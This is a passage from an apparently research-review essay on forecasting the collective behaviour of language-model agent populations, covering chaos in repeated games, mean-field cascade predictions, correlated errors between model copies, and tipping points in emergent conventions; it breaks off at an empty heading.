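None of these theorems applies directly to language-model agents. The models' weights are usually fixed while the agents run, so an agent can learn from earlier rounds only by reading about them in its context. It may not respond to this history in the way the learning rules specify.

Chaos is also harder to define when agents exchange text. Two agents that see only the last ten rounds and always answer the same prompt in the same way must eventually repeat themselves, as a finite cellular automaton must. Above temperature 0, their play is partly random. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) avoids both problems by feeding a small model's output back to it as continuous numbers instead of chosen tokens. In one run the Lyapunov exponent was 0.091 per step, a sign of chaos, but the chaos was not visible in the most probable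 tokens, which kept repeating the same seven-token cycle.

The largest recent experiment on repeated play found simple cycles. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs of agents running the same model played ten rounds of one of four two-move games, at temperature 0.8. In half of the 19,200 pairs, the agents exchanged a one-sentence message before each move.

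Without messages, agents changed their move between rounds 63.8% of the time. Players who choose at random with fixed probabilities change at most 50% of the time, so the agents must have been responding to the history. Most of the switching came from two models, Qwen and Granite. Among Qwen agents, 91.5% changed their move in every round. Often both players in a pair alternated together. Copying the partner's last move cannot produce this pattern. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend not to repeat their latest answer, but they did not test this by presenting the history differently.

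Messages reduced switching to 18.9% on average, but increased it in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting. Less switching does not necessarily mean more predictable play, because an agent that alternates every round is as easy to forecast as one that never changes. Ten rounds are also too few to tell a lasting cycle from a temporary one.

A second experiment tested whether identical agents overreact together, as the drivers do. In the Minority Game, players choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, mixed a stronger and a weaker Gemini model in groups of 11. Suppose that each weaker agent leans toward one side, choosing it with probability ½ + s, and each stronger agent chooses the opposite side with probability q. The stronger agents win until they are so numerous that they crowd their own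 side, which happens when their share of the group reaches

2s / (2s + 2q − 1)

With s = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the threshold is 25%. In the experiment, the threshold calculated from the estimated values of s and q was 14%, and the stronger model's advantage disappeared at about 13%. When 55% of the agents used the stronger model, those agents did worse than the rest.

The close match is partly luck, since the prediction had a 95% range of 7% to 25%. A control in which the stronger agents shared a rule that ignored the crowd also reproduced the loss. The experiment is therefore better evidence that copies of a model make similar choices than that they respond to the crowd. Giving each agent a private random number did not restore the advantage, because few agents based their choice on it. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that agents also failed to coordinate well in a related game,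 where they did no better than humans or simple programs at sharing a bar with limited space.

Other work found that agents settle. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), language-model travellers chose between two routes for 20 days and ended up with equal travel times. In another routing game, *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) found that play came closer to equilibrium when agents read a summary of past rounds than when they read the full chat history. The format of an agent's memory may therefore matter as much as memory loss does in Galla and Farmer's model.

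*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if they update their beliefs about their opponents correctly and learn to respond almost optimally. This is consistent with the chaos theorems, which concern players who follow a different rule. Experiments are needed to show whether a particular language model meets the conditions, and the paper examines one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, playing against itself in five repeated games.

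The replicator equation may describe agents' owners better than the agents themselves. If owners copy whichever agents earn most, successful types spread even though no individual agent learns. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) measured how much agents with three personas earned against one another in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and put the payoffs into the equation. Without communication, which persona came to dominate could depend on the population's initial mix. The neutral persona was a stable end state in 86% of the draws, and another persona was one in 26%. The equation could not have produced chaos here, because the shares of three types vary in only two dimensions and a smooth deterministic flow needs at least three to be chaotic.

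None of these experiments on language-model agents tested directly for chaos, and neither did the Prisoner's Dilemma study by Ye and colleagues. Most measured how often agents changed their moves, how much they earned or how close they came to equilibrium. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) ran a rock-paper-scissors tournament between six models and compared how often they chose each move with the equilibrium frequencies. This comparison cannot rule out chaos, because chaotic learners can match those frequencies on average.

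A direct test for chaos would change one past move in a game's history and compare the altered and unaltered games over hundreds of rounds. Experimenters can read the probability of each move from an open-weight model, as Lorè and colleagues did, so they could track differences too small to change any move.

The theorems may apply more closely when developers train models against one another, because the weights then change in small steps, as the probabilities do in the learning rules. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* warns that steady rewards during such training can make the models look as if they have settled while their strategies are still cycling.

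## Predicting the population from measurements of one agent

The theorems about learning assume a rule for how agents react to one another, but with language-model agents, researchers can measure the reaction. An experimenter can send an agent the same prompt 200 times without the agent remembering the earlier occasions, which can't be done with a person. An agent also behaves the same way in a measurement as in a population if it receives the same prompt, as Baumann and Starnini point out, whereas people may act differently in a laboratory. The ability to measure agents this way is the strongest reason to expect their populations to be predictable, because a forecaster who knows what one agent does in every situation it can meet should be able to calculate what the whole population will do.

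### How the calculation works

The forecaster first measures the agent's response function, which is the probability that it takes an action given what it sees other agents doing. The forecaster then assumes that some share of the population already takes the action, works out what agents would then see, and averages the response function over those observations. The result is the share that will take the action next. If this equals the assumed share, the population can settle at that share.

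Suppose that in every round, each agent in a large population looks at two others at random and then supports or opposes a proposal. Measurements show that it supports the proposal 10% of the time if neither of them does, 50% if one does and 80% if both do. If a share x of the population currently supports the proposal, an agent sees no supporters with probability (1 − x)², one with probability 2x(1 − x) and two with probability x². The share in the next round is therefore

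G(x) = 0.1(1 − x)² + 0.5 · 2x(1 − x) + 0.8x² = 0.1 + 0.8x − 0.1x²

The population can settle where G(x) = x, which happens at about 41%. Support approaches this level from either extreme, rising from 0% to 10% and then 18%, or falling from 100% to 80% and then 68%. Near 41%, the slope of G, written G′, is 0.72, so each round multiplies the remaining gap by about 0.72. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore negative (ln 0.72, or about −0.33 per round), and a forecast of 41% stays good at any horizon.

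A mean-field theory can predict a population's behaviour from measurements of one agent by replacing that agent's particular partners with an average over the population. Physicists use such theories for magnets, and *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) applied the idea to language models by measuring a "majority force", the strength with which agents follow the group. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) fitted one S-shaped curve to the responses of three models in groups of 20 to 500. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that interaction can create collective biases absent in individual models, so the measurement has to include other agents' behaviour.

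### Cascades among a thousand agents

Baumann and Starnini tested the method on their memoryless agents, which decide whether to share a post. Each population had 1,000 agents running Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. The four posts called for limiting migration, stopping migration, defunding the police and a right to own guns. Each cascade starts with a random fraction of agents, the seeds, sharing the post. An agent is queried again whenever more of its contacts have shared the post, so it can decline at first and still share later. The cascade ends when a round adds no new sharers.

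Two of the three types of network linked agents at random, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. In the third type, most agents had three to five contacts, but a few hubs had far more, up to 155.

The response function f(m,k) is the probability that an agent with k contacts shares the post when m of those contacts have shared it. For each post and each pair of m and k, Baumann and Starnini sent the prompt 200 times and used the fraction of YES answers to estimate f(m,k), with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. They covered 147 values of k.

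Whether an agent shared a post depended on how many contacts it had, as well as the proportion of them that had shared it. Agents shared at most 1% of the time when 2 out of 10 contacts had shared, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 out of 100 had. Agents with 20 contacts needed about 30% of them to share before they were more likely than not to follow, while agents with 152 contacts needed only about 10%. The content of the post mattered most to agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared, the agent shared the gun post 82% of the time and each of the other posts at most 23% of the time.

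An agent that ends up with m sharing contacts has had m chances to share. Without memory, its decisions are independent, so the probability that it has shared by then is

F(m,k) = 1 − [1 − f(1,k)] · [1 − f(2,k)] · … · [1 − f(m,k)]

For example, if an agent shares with probability 10% at the first query, 20% at the second and 40% at the third, the probability that it has shared by the end is 1 − 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.6, or about 57%.

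Next comes the average over what agents see. Let q be the probability that a random link leads to an agent that has shared, and s the fraction of seeds. Then

q = s + (1 − s) · Σₖ wₖ · A(k,q)

Here wₖ is the probability that the link leads to an agent with k contacts. It is larger for hubs, since more links lead to them. A(k,q) is the average of F when each of that agent's other k − 1 contacts has shared with probability q. In this equation, an agent has shared either because it was a seed or because its other contacts persuaded it. Baumann and Starnini started from q = 0, put each result back into the right-hand side until q stopped changing, and calculated the final number of sharers from that value.

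The results closely matched the full simulations for every post and network. On the random network with five contacts per agent, the calculation implied that a post needed 5.8% to 21.1% of agents as seeds to reach half the population, depending on the post, compared with 5.9% to 20.6% in the simulations. On the network with hubs, the calculated range was 4.4% to 13.3% and the simulated range was 5.6% to 14.7%.

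Baumann and Starnini expected this agreement. Their agents had no memory and saw only the post, m and k, so f(m,k) describes them completely, and replacing each agent with a weighted coin should change nothing. The agreement confirms that mean-field theory can handle these networks, but it is weak evidence about agents with histories, personas and real messages, whose responses may depend on too many things to measure. Even here, the post about the police spread slightly earlier than predicted. It also spread earlier among the agents than among weighted coins on the same networks, which points to small errors in the measured response rather than in the theory.

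The full measurement took about two million queries per post. Simulating a cascade on the network with hubs takes at most about 6,000 queries, because each agent gets no more than one query per contact, so two million would have been enough for more than 300 full simulations. The measurement saves queries only if the forecaster reuses it for other networks and seed fractions, which is a forecast of the second kind. Most of the queries were needed to cover the hubs. No agent in the two random networks had more than 18 contacts, and covering every case up to 18 takes only about 34,000 queries.

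### Leaving out the number of contacts

Earlier studies gave every agent the same response function. To find out how much this matters, Baumann and Starnini replaced f(m,k) with several simpler versions and compared the results with those of the full measurement. The table gives the error in the final fraction of agents that had shared the post, averaged over all four posts and three networks.

| Response given to every agent | Average error, percentage points |
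|---|---|
| Average over all numbers of contacts, each counted once | 14 |
| Average weighted by how many agents have each number | 9 |
| Average weighted by how many links lead to them | 8 |
| Response with 155 contacts, read as a proportion | 34 |
| Response with 155 contacts, read as a count | 45 |

The unweighted average fails on the network with hubs because agents with ten or more contacts account for 94% of the average but only 11% of the population. These agents share when a smaller proportion of their contacts have shared, so the predicted cascade takes off from almost no seeds. A prediction based on the largest hub's response depends entirely on whether that response is taken to depend on the proportion or the number of contacts who have shared. If it is the proportion, every post is predicted to spread, because one sharer among three contacts has the same effect as a third of the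 hub's many contacts sharing. No post is predicted to spread if it is the number, since an agent with three contacts can never see enough sharers.

Averaging causes no error on a network where every agent has the same number of contacts. The error grows as the numbers of contacts become more unequal, but Baumann and Starnini found no correction factor that works for every post. Forecasters therefore need to measure responses under the conditions in which the agents will act.

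Interaction also enlarges small errors in the measured response. Suppose that in the example of agents who look at two others, every measured probability is 1 percentage point too low. The true level of support is then about 3.5 points higher than the calculated one. One extra supporter leads on average to 0.72 more in the next round, those lead to 0.72² more in the round after, and so on. The total is

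1 + G′ + G′² + … = 1 / (1 − G′)

Baumann and Starnini call this quantity the susceptibility. It is 3.5 when G′ is 0.72, 20 when G′ is 0.95 and 100 when G′ is 0.99. At G′ = 1 it becomes infinite, and the population is at a tipping point. The formula describes only small shifts, so it cannot give the size of the jump at that point, but it shows that whether a post spreads at all is the hardest thing to predict from an imperfect measurement.

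### Agents that exchange arguments

Most deployed agents read one another's words as well as a count. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied about 10,000 communities that exchanged written arguments, usually with 32 agents and eight rounds. Each community considered a maths problem with two possible answers or a political statement to accept or reject. Agents had different personas or areas of mathematical expertise, and each had friendly ties to some agents and unfriendly ties to others. In every round, an agent read two lists of the latest messages, one from sources it tended to agree with and one from sources it tended to disagree with. It then voted five times, took the majority as its answer and wrote a short message giving one reason.

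To predict the answers, El and colleagues adapted the Ising model of magnetism, in which atoms point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours, while heat flips them at random. In simplified notation, their rule is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)), with h = a·F + b·U + g

F is the number of friendly contacts that answered yes minus the number that answered no, and U is the same difference for unfriendly contacts. The term g is the agent's own leaning, estimated from its persona and the question. If h is 1, the agent answers yes 73% of the time.

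They fitted a, b and g to the changes of answer they observed in whole communities, then tested the rule on new questions. Baumann and Starnini instead queried single agents under controlled conditions.

Agents rarely changed their answers, so a forecast of "no change" would usually be right. El and colleagues therefore measured accuracy separately for changes to yes, changes to no, repeated yes answers and repeated no answers, then averaged the four. Always predicting no change gives a balanced accuracy of 50% one round ahead. Their rule scored 75–86% one round ahead, and 61–77% over whole runs when given only the agents' opening answers.

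The decline is larger when the rule is compared with simpler forecasts. These forecasts copied the agent's answer, used only its leaning, or added the community's average answer to that leaning. One round ahead, the rule beat the best of them by 7 to 28 points, depending on the model, the type of question and the test set. Over whole runs, its advantage was between 0.1 and 13 points. Much of the rule's skill therefore disappears within eight rounds, though the average over a run doesn't reveal when. The result also depends on the score used, since in plain accuracy over whole runs, at least one simple forecast beat the rule in 11 of 16 comparisons. A variant of the rule that allows for agents keeping their old answers lost in six of the 16.

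Some of this decline is unavoidable. El and colleagues ran each community four times with identical personas, ties and questions, so that only the random sampling differed. The runs often ended differently, with the initial majority surviving in one and losing in another. Even a perfect rule could not have predicted from the opening answers whether the majority would survive.

The mix of outcomes was easier to predict. The researchers used the rule to simulate many communities and estimate what proportion would keep their majority, reverse it, split, or reach a majority from an even start. These estimates were off by about 3 percentage points on average for maths and 5 for politics, with a largest error of about 10 points. The rule also worked for a community of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with balanced accuracies of 80–82 one round ahead and 67–70 over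 whole runs.

The rule uses only which answer each message supports, so it loses some information. When El and colleagues gave correct and incorrect contacts separate weights on the maths problems, correct friendly contacts had more influence in all four main models. A count of answers is therefore a useful but incomplete summary of an argument, even when every question has only two answers and agents read only the latest messages.

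### Cheap stand-ins for agents

Once researchers know how an agent responds, they can replace it with a small program. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, fitted such programs, with 2 to 12 parameters, to a few hundred or a few thousand language-model decisions, then used them to simulate large societies on a laptop. For a simulated economy where households decide each month how much to consume and whether to work, 3,000 decisions from DeepSeek cost $0.44.

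In the published version of that economy, which used GPT agents, unemployment and inflation had a correlation of −0.62. Itkin's stand-ins gave −0.73 or −0.66 when the prompt asked DeepSeek to reason first, and −0.43 or +0.04 when it did not. Related models gave −0.78 and −0.84. A stand-in therefore represents one model with one prompt, and a different model or prompt may produce very different behaviour.

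In the same simulated economy, unemployment and output have a correlation of −0.92, which researchers often cite as realistic. When Itkin made households decide whether to work by tossing a coin, the correlation was −0.998, because the program calculates output almost directly from the number of people working. Matching a known pattern is therefore evidence about the agents only if random agents don't also match it.

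Predicting a population requires an accurate model of the agents' surroundings as well as a good response function. In a well-known simulated town of 25 agents, news of a party reached 13 of them. Itkin's stand-ins for these agents spread the news to 11.4 on average when each had about six acquaintances, but to about 7 with four and 19 with ten. In a simulated stock market, stand-ins for traders did not produce the usual extreme price movements until Itkin strengthened the effect of trades on prices. The strength of that effect cannot be found by measuring a trader.

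An agent with memory takes more queries to measure. Itkin found that DeepSeek's attitude moved 27% of the way toward the view in its current interaction, and that earlier interactions carried 47% as much weight, nearly all of it from the most recent few. A forecaster could include these earlier interactions, but each one multiplies the number of situations to measure. An agent that sees one of ten possible counts each round has ten situations. If it responds to the last three rounds, it has 1,000, which would take 200,000 queries at 200 per situation.

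Other projects use the same idea at larger scales. *GenWorld* (2026) samples a model's decisions repeatedly and stores the probabilities in lookup tables for a city of more than 200,000 agents. *APS* (2026) describes a neural network that learned from 8 million decisions in a run with 1 million agents and then simulated 10 million agents. The network generally needs new training data for a new model, prompt format or topic. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) replaces a market agent with a program that runs without a language model and still carries the agent's free-form intermediate reasoning.

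### Matching averages with opposite effects

A stand-in for an agent can choose each action as often as the original does and still produce the opposite collective outcome. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Bias Cascade* with a two-round game. Two players each choose 0 or 1 in each round, and they succeed if their second-round choices match. Both choose at random in the first round, and Player A always repeats its first choice in the second round.

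If Player B learns nothing about A's choice, B also repeats its own choice, and they match half the time. If B sees A's first choice, a follower copies it and they always match, while a contrarian does the opposite and they never match. Showing B the choice therefore raises the success rate by 1/2 with a follower and lowers it by 1/2 with a contrarian. Yet in every round, with or without this information, both types of B choose 1 exactly half the time.

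Zheng and colleagues use the follower to represent a person and the contrarian to represent a faulty simulation of that person, but the proof also applies to an AI agent and its stand-in. A forecaster who knows only how often agents share posts could mistake a follower for a contrarian. The function f(m,k) prevents this mistake when agents respond only to how many of their contacts share the post, because it records a separate probability for each number. The forecaster could still make the mistake if agents also respond to something the measurement leaves out, such as who shared the post.

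### When large numbers help

The mean-field calculation ignores chance, which is reasonable if the population is large and its agents' random choices are independent. If a single choice has a standard deviation of σ, the average of N independent choices has a standard deviation of σ/√N. For agents that answer yes half the time, σ is 0.5, so the share answering yes has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points among 10 agents and 1.6 among 1,000.

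This breaks down if agents tend to deviate in the same direction. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' deviations. The variance of the average is

σ²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

The first term shrinks as the population grows, but the second approaches σ²ρ. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit for agents that vote on an answer. The number of independent agents that would give the same variance is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) (*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, 2026). With 1,000 agents and a correlation of only 0.05, this number is about 20, and the share answering yes varies by 11 points instead of the 1.6 expected if the agents were independent. Increasing the population to a million would hardly reduce this variation, because the equivalent number of independent agents cannot exceed 1/ρ, which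 is 20.

Correlations can be far higher between agents that run the same model. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 numerical estimation questions. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91 across questions, so 30 agents were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74–79% expected if the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question.

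The high correlation arose because a model overestimated some quantities and underestimated others, and every copy did the same. On any one question, the agents' remaining errors were almost uncorrelated. A forecaster can still measure the shared tendency by querying the model about the question at hand, and so predict the average answer of 1,000 copies very well, even if that answer is wrong. Measurements from other questions do not allow this. Likewise, a forecaster who had measured only the two migration posts would have badly underestimated how readily agents with few contacts share the gun post.

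Answers from different models can still be strongly correlated. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the correlation was 0.59, which makes 30 such answers equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture.

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) provides an extreme case. Zhang asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for daily calls on 24 large US-listed stocks. When all three gave a call on the same stock, they all said "buy" at least 95% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Zhang did not count advice to hold as a call, and models that always say "buy" are right or wrong together whatever they know, so the correlation mostly measures a shared habit. The models' recommendations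 were much easier to predict than whether those recommendations would be right.

Correlation between agents damages a forecast more when its cause changes from day to day and the forecaster cannot measure that cause in advance. Itkin simulated this by giving stand-ins for DeepSeek slightly wrong information about the economy. When each agent had its own error, the errors in their consumption decisions averaged out as the population grew. When all the agents in a community had the same error, the errors in their decisions averaged out only with more communities, not with more agents in each. An agent population that reads a few popular news feeds may therefore be less predictable than its size suggests.

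Even independent errors in agents' beliefs may not cancel if the agents' response to those beliefs is strongly curved. Suppose agents act only if they believe more than half of the others do. The true share is 45%, but half the agents misread it as 55% and the rest as 35%. Their beliefs are right on average, but half the agents act, whereas none would if they all saw the true figure. In Itkin's simulations, the decision to work had this kind of curved response, and its error stayed at 0.018 regardless of the number of agents.

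Interaction also adds shared variation, because a chance rise in support affects what every agent may see in the next round. In the example where support settles at 41%, random choices by 1,000 agents move the share by about 1.6 percentage points in a single round. Each round passes on 72% of any deviation (G′ = 0.72), so the accumulated variation is larger by a factor of 1/√(1 − G′²), or about 2.2 points. If G′ were 0.99, the same formula would give about 11 points, as much as a correlation of 0.05 produces among agents that do not interact. A large population is therefore much less predictable near a tipping point, even if every agent makes its own random choices.

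## Tipping points, group size and accidents of history

A population of agents can be hard to forecast even if its behaviour isn't chaotic, because it may have several stable outcomes and early chance events can determine which one it reaches. Once it has settled, small disturbances die out and its future is easy to predict.

Suppose 1,000 agents need a name for something, and two names are equally good. Everyone ends up using the first name in half of all runs and the second in the other half. The average final share of the first name is 50%, but no run ends there, so a forecast of 50% is always wrong by 50 percentage points. The best available forecast is an equal chance of 0% and 100%. Such outcomes are path-dependent, meaning they depend on the order of early events as well as the rules.

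### Pólya's urn

A model by the mathematician George Pólya shows how early accidents can have permanent effects. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each red draw makes further red draws more likely.

The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 · 2/3, or one third. Two blues are equally likely, and so is one of each. The pattern holds for longer sequences, so after 100 draws every total from 0 to 100 reds is equally likely. As the draws continue, the share of red balls settles at a fixed value, but before the first draw that value could be anything between 0 and 100%.

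Uncertainty about the final share falls with every draw, and early draws matter most. After n draws, the remaining variance is on average 2/(n + 2) of the initial variance, so the first draw removes a third of the initial variance and the first ten remove 83%. Changing the colour of the first ball drawn moves the expected final share by 33 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the hundredth.

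In a chaotic system, errors grow over time. Lorenz's two weather runs matched at first but later lost all resemblance, and starting again from a new measurement leads to the same growth of errors. By contrast, after 98 draws from the urn, only 2% of the original variance remains, however far ahead the forecast reaches. When a forecast is made can therefore matter more than how far ahead it looks.

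### Songs and retweets

Real populations usually have only one history, which makes it hard to tell whether an outcome came from merit or accident. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment that avoided this problem by creating several histories at once. The researchers offered 48 unknown songs to 14,341 people on a website. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others each entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

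The worlds produced different hits. A song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the group that saw no download counts, which showed how much difference to expect by chance. The worlds differed even more when the website ranked the songs by downloads, which made other people's choices more prominent. Merit still had some effect. The songs that did best without social influence rarely did badly with it, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

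Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, looked for the same limit in a population with a single history. They used a dataset of 852 million tweets to try to predict how many retweets a link on Twitter would get, based only on information available before each tweet. The content of a tweet explained less than 5% of the variance. Their best model explained 48%, and the user's past success alone did almost as well. Explaining 48% of the variance reduces the typical error by only 28% compared with always guessing the average.

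Using a post's early popularity, which Martin and colleagues call "peeking", makes forecasts much more accurate. In Pólya's urn, for example, nothing known before the first draw helps to predict the final share, but the first ten draws explain 83% of its variance.

The evidence that predictions on Twitter have a ceiling is indirect. Extra data stopped improving them, but some important predictor could still be missing. Martin and colleagues also simulated cascades on an artificial network, where they knew everything in advance. Predictions there could be much more accurate, but even small errors in estimating a post's appeal lowered the ceiling considerably. Experimenters can measure the ceiling for an agent population more directly by rerunning the population from the same start and recording how much the outcomes vary.

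### How strongly agents follow the majority

In Pólya's urn, the chance of drawing a red ball equals the share of red balls, so that share can settle at any value. AI agents often choose the majority option with a probability higher than its share, and the population then moves toward one extreme or the other.

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* measured this tendency in ten models. The room of 1,000 agents that Öz described comes from this research. One agent at a time saw a list of everyone else's choices between two meaningless labels and chose again, with no memory of earlier rounds. Let m be the share of agents choosing the first label minus the share choosing the second. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first label was close to

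P = ½ · [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the majority force. Suppose 60% of agents hold the first label, so m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent chooses that label with 55% probability, and the majority tends to shrink. If β is 2, the probability is 69%, and the majority tends to grow until about 98% of agents agree.

When β is below 1, the population stays near an even split, so a forecast of 50% is correct. That forecast fails once β exceeds 1, because one label takes over.

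Full agreement requires an even stronger majority force. An agent that sees everyone else agree still dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so N agents produce about N · e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number is below one only if β exceeds (ln N)/2, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most of the models, β also fell as the group grew, so each of these models had a group size beyond which full agreement was practically impossible. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still coordinated at 1,000, the largest size tested.

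These limits may not apply to newer models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, a later paper from the same group, confirmed that more advanced models follow the majority more closely. A group can also exceed its limit and still be nearly unanimous. At β = 2, a population of 1,000 is far too large for full agreement, but about 98% of its agents still share the same opinion.

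### Two outcomes, and the start that selects between them

The experiment with meaningless labels swapped their names at random so that neither had an advantage. The later paper used 100 pairs of real opinions and nine models, and added a bias h to the formula:

P = ½ · [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

A positive h means the agents lean toward the first opinion. If h is large, the population always ends up favouring that opinion. If h is small and β is above 1, the population has two stable outcomes and can remain at the opinion its members lean against. At β = 2, this can happen for values of h up to about 0.27. A bias of that size affects an agent as much as seeing 13 more agents in every 100 hold the preferred opinion.

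When 50 Gemma 3 agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved toward the first. When 10% held the first opinion at the start, nearly every run ended with the second. With 30%, some runs ended with the first and others with the second. The outcome was therefore easy to forecast from most starting splits, but hard near the boundary between the two outcomes. For "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the bias toward renewable energy was strong enough that every run ended with it, whatever the starting split.

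The researchers calculated from the measured β and h that more than 60% of the opinion pairs had two stable outcomes for this Gemma model, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 Mini. They then tested 20 pairs per model by starting populations with 95% of agents holding the less favoured opinion. The calculation correctly predicted which populations would keep that majority and which would return to the favoured opinion.

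A population with two stable outcomes can also stay changed after the influence that changed it is gone, an effect physicists call hysteresis. The researchers added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50 Gemma agents discussing gender. The group switched sides and did not switch back when the stubborn agents left. The change lasted even though the agents had no memory, because they saw one another's current opinions. With the energy opinions, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

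The researchers also calculated how many stubborn agents would tip each population, and their predictions matched the observed numbers well on average. In some cases, fewer than 10% were enough. In the test, they raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents in steps, with 50 updates after each step. If each update involved one agent, as in the paper's other simulations, the average agent chose only once before the next step. Some of the apparent hysteresis could then be slow adjustment. The experiment in which the stubborn agents left is better evidence that the change in the population was permanent.

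### Growth that stops

Near an even split, small differences grow much as they do in a chaotic system. With two unbiased options, the formula implies that a small lead grows at an average rate of β − 1 per round, where each agent updates once per round on average. At β = 2, the lead multiplies by about 2.7 every round. Two runs that differ by a single agent may therefore move apart exponentially and end at opposite extremes. An experimenter who measured only the first few rounds would find a positive divergence slope and might conclude that the population was chaotic.

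The experimenter can distinguish the two by making the same small change again after the population has settled. The difference grows again if the system is chaotic, but shrinks if the population has settled on an option, with less than half of it remaining after one round at β = 2. The committees that Shimao and colleagues studied might have diverged in either way, since their runs also split between different decisions.

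### Conventions among agents with memory

Agents that remember earlier encounters can develop a shared preference that none of them had at the start. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) paired 24 agents at random and asked each to choose a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw its last five encounters but was not told that it belonged to a larger population. In three of the four models, every agent was using the same letter by round 15. Agents also reached agreement in a population of 200, and when they could choose from all 26 letters.

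Populations settled on some letters more often than others, even when their agents had no initial preference. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents without memories chose M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, which is not statistically different from an even split. By their third encounter, the agents chose M 56.3% of the time.

The cause was an asymmetry in how the agents responded to their history. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. A forecaster who measured only first choices would give both letters an equal chance, but measuring the response to every history would reveal the bias.

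Flint Ashery and colleagues then tested how firmly a population held its convention. They started with populations in which every agent used and remembered only one letter, then introduced committed agents, which always played the other. In Llama 3 70B, a committed minority of 2%, or about one agent in 48, could overturn the weaker convention. The highest threshold for any model was 67%, in Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker convention without any committed agents. Earlier laboratory experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%.

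These thresholds depend partly on how long the researchers waited for a change. For most models, they counted only changes within 30 rounds, so smaller minorities might succeed if they had longer. All four models also date from 2024 or earlier. Even so, the thresholds vary so widely that one measured in a particular model can't be assumed to hold for another, and one measured in people can't be assumed to hold for agents.

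### When large groups become deterministic

The same research group later studied how the number of agents affects which convention wins. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters has only 1,365 possible memories. Flint and colleagues measured a model's choice probabilities for each, then used the results to simulate populations far larger than they could have run with language models. They tested four models and 11 pairs of words.

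In small groups, either word could win, but one word won more and more often as groups grew. The figures below are for GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African".

| Number of agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A simplified example shows why size has this effect. Suppose each agent's first choice is a coin toss, and the population then settles on the stronger word unless fewer than 45% of those choices favour it. By chance, the stronger word's share falls below 45% in about 38% of groups of 10 and 14% of groups of 100, but in fewer than 0.1% of groups of 1,000. Random choices average out in larger groups, so the share is rarely that far from half.

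The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Small groups can also favour a different word from large ones. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay", so a developer who tested pairs of agents would have predicted the wrong word for a group of a thousand.

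Once they were large enough, Llama populations often failed to reach a consensus when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". In the mean-field equations, full agreement on either word in these pairs is not reliably stable, which explains the failure.

These results are compatible with the limits on coordination in the experiment with meaningless labels. In that experiment, agents saw everyone's choices and the researchers removed any preference between the options, whereas Flint and colleagues had agents meet one partner at a time and chose words that were likely to reveal a bias. A large population makes the winner predictable only if something favours one option. If two options are truly equivalent and the population starts evenly divided, it starts exactly on the boundary, and the winner is as hard to predict with a million agents as with ten.

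### Contagious cheating

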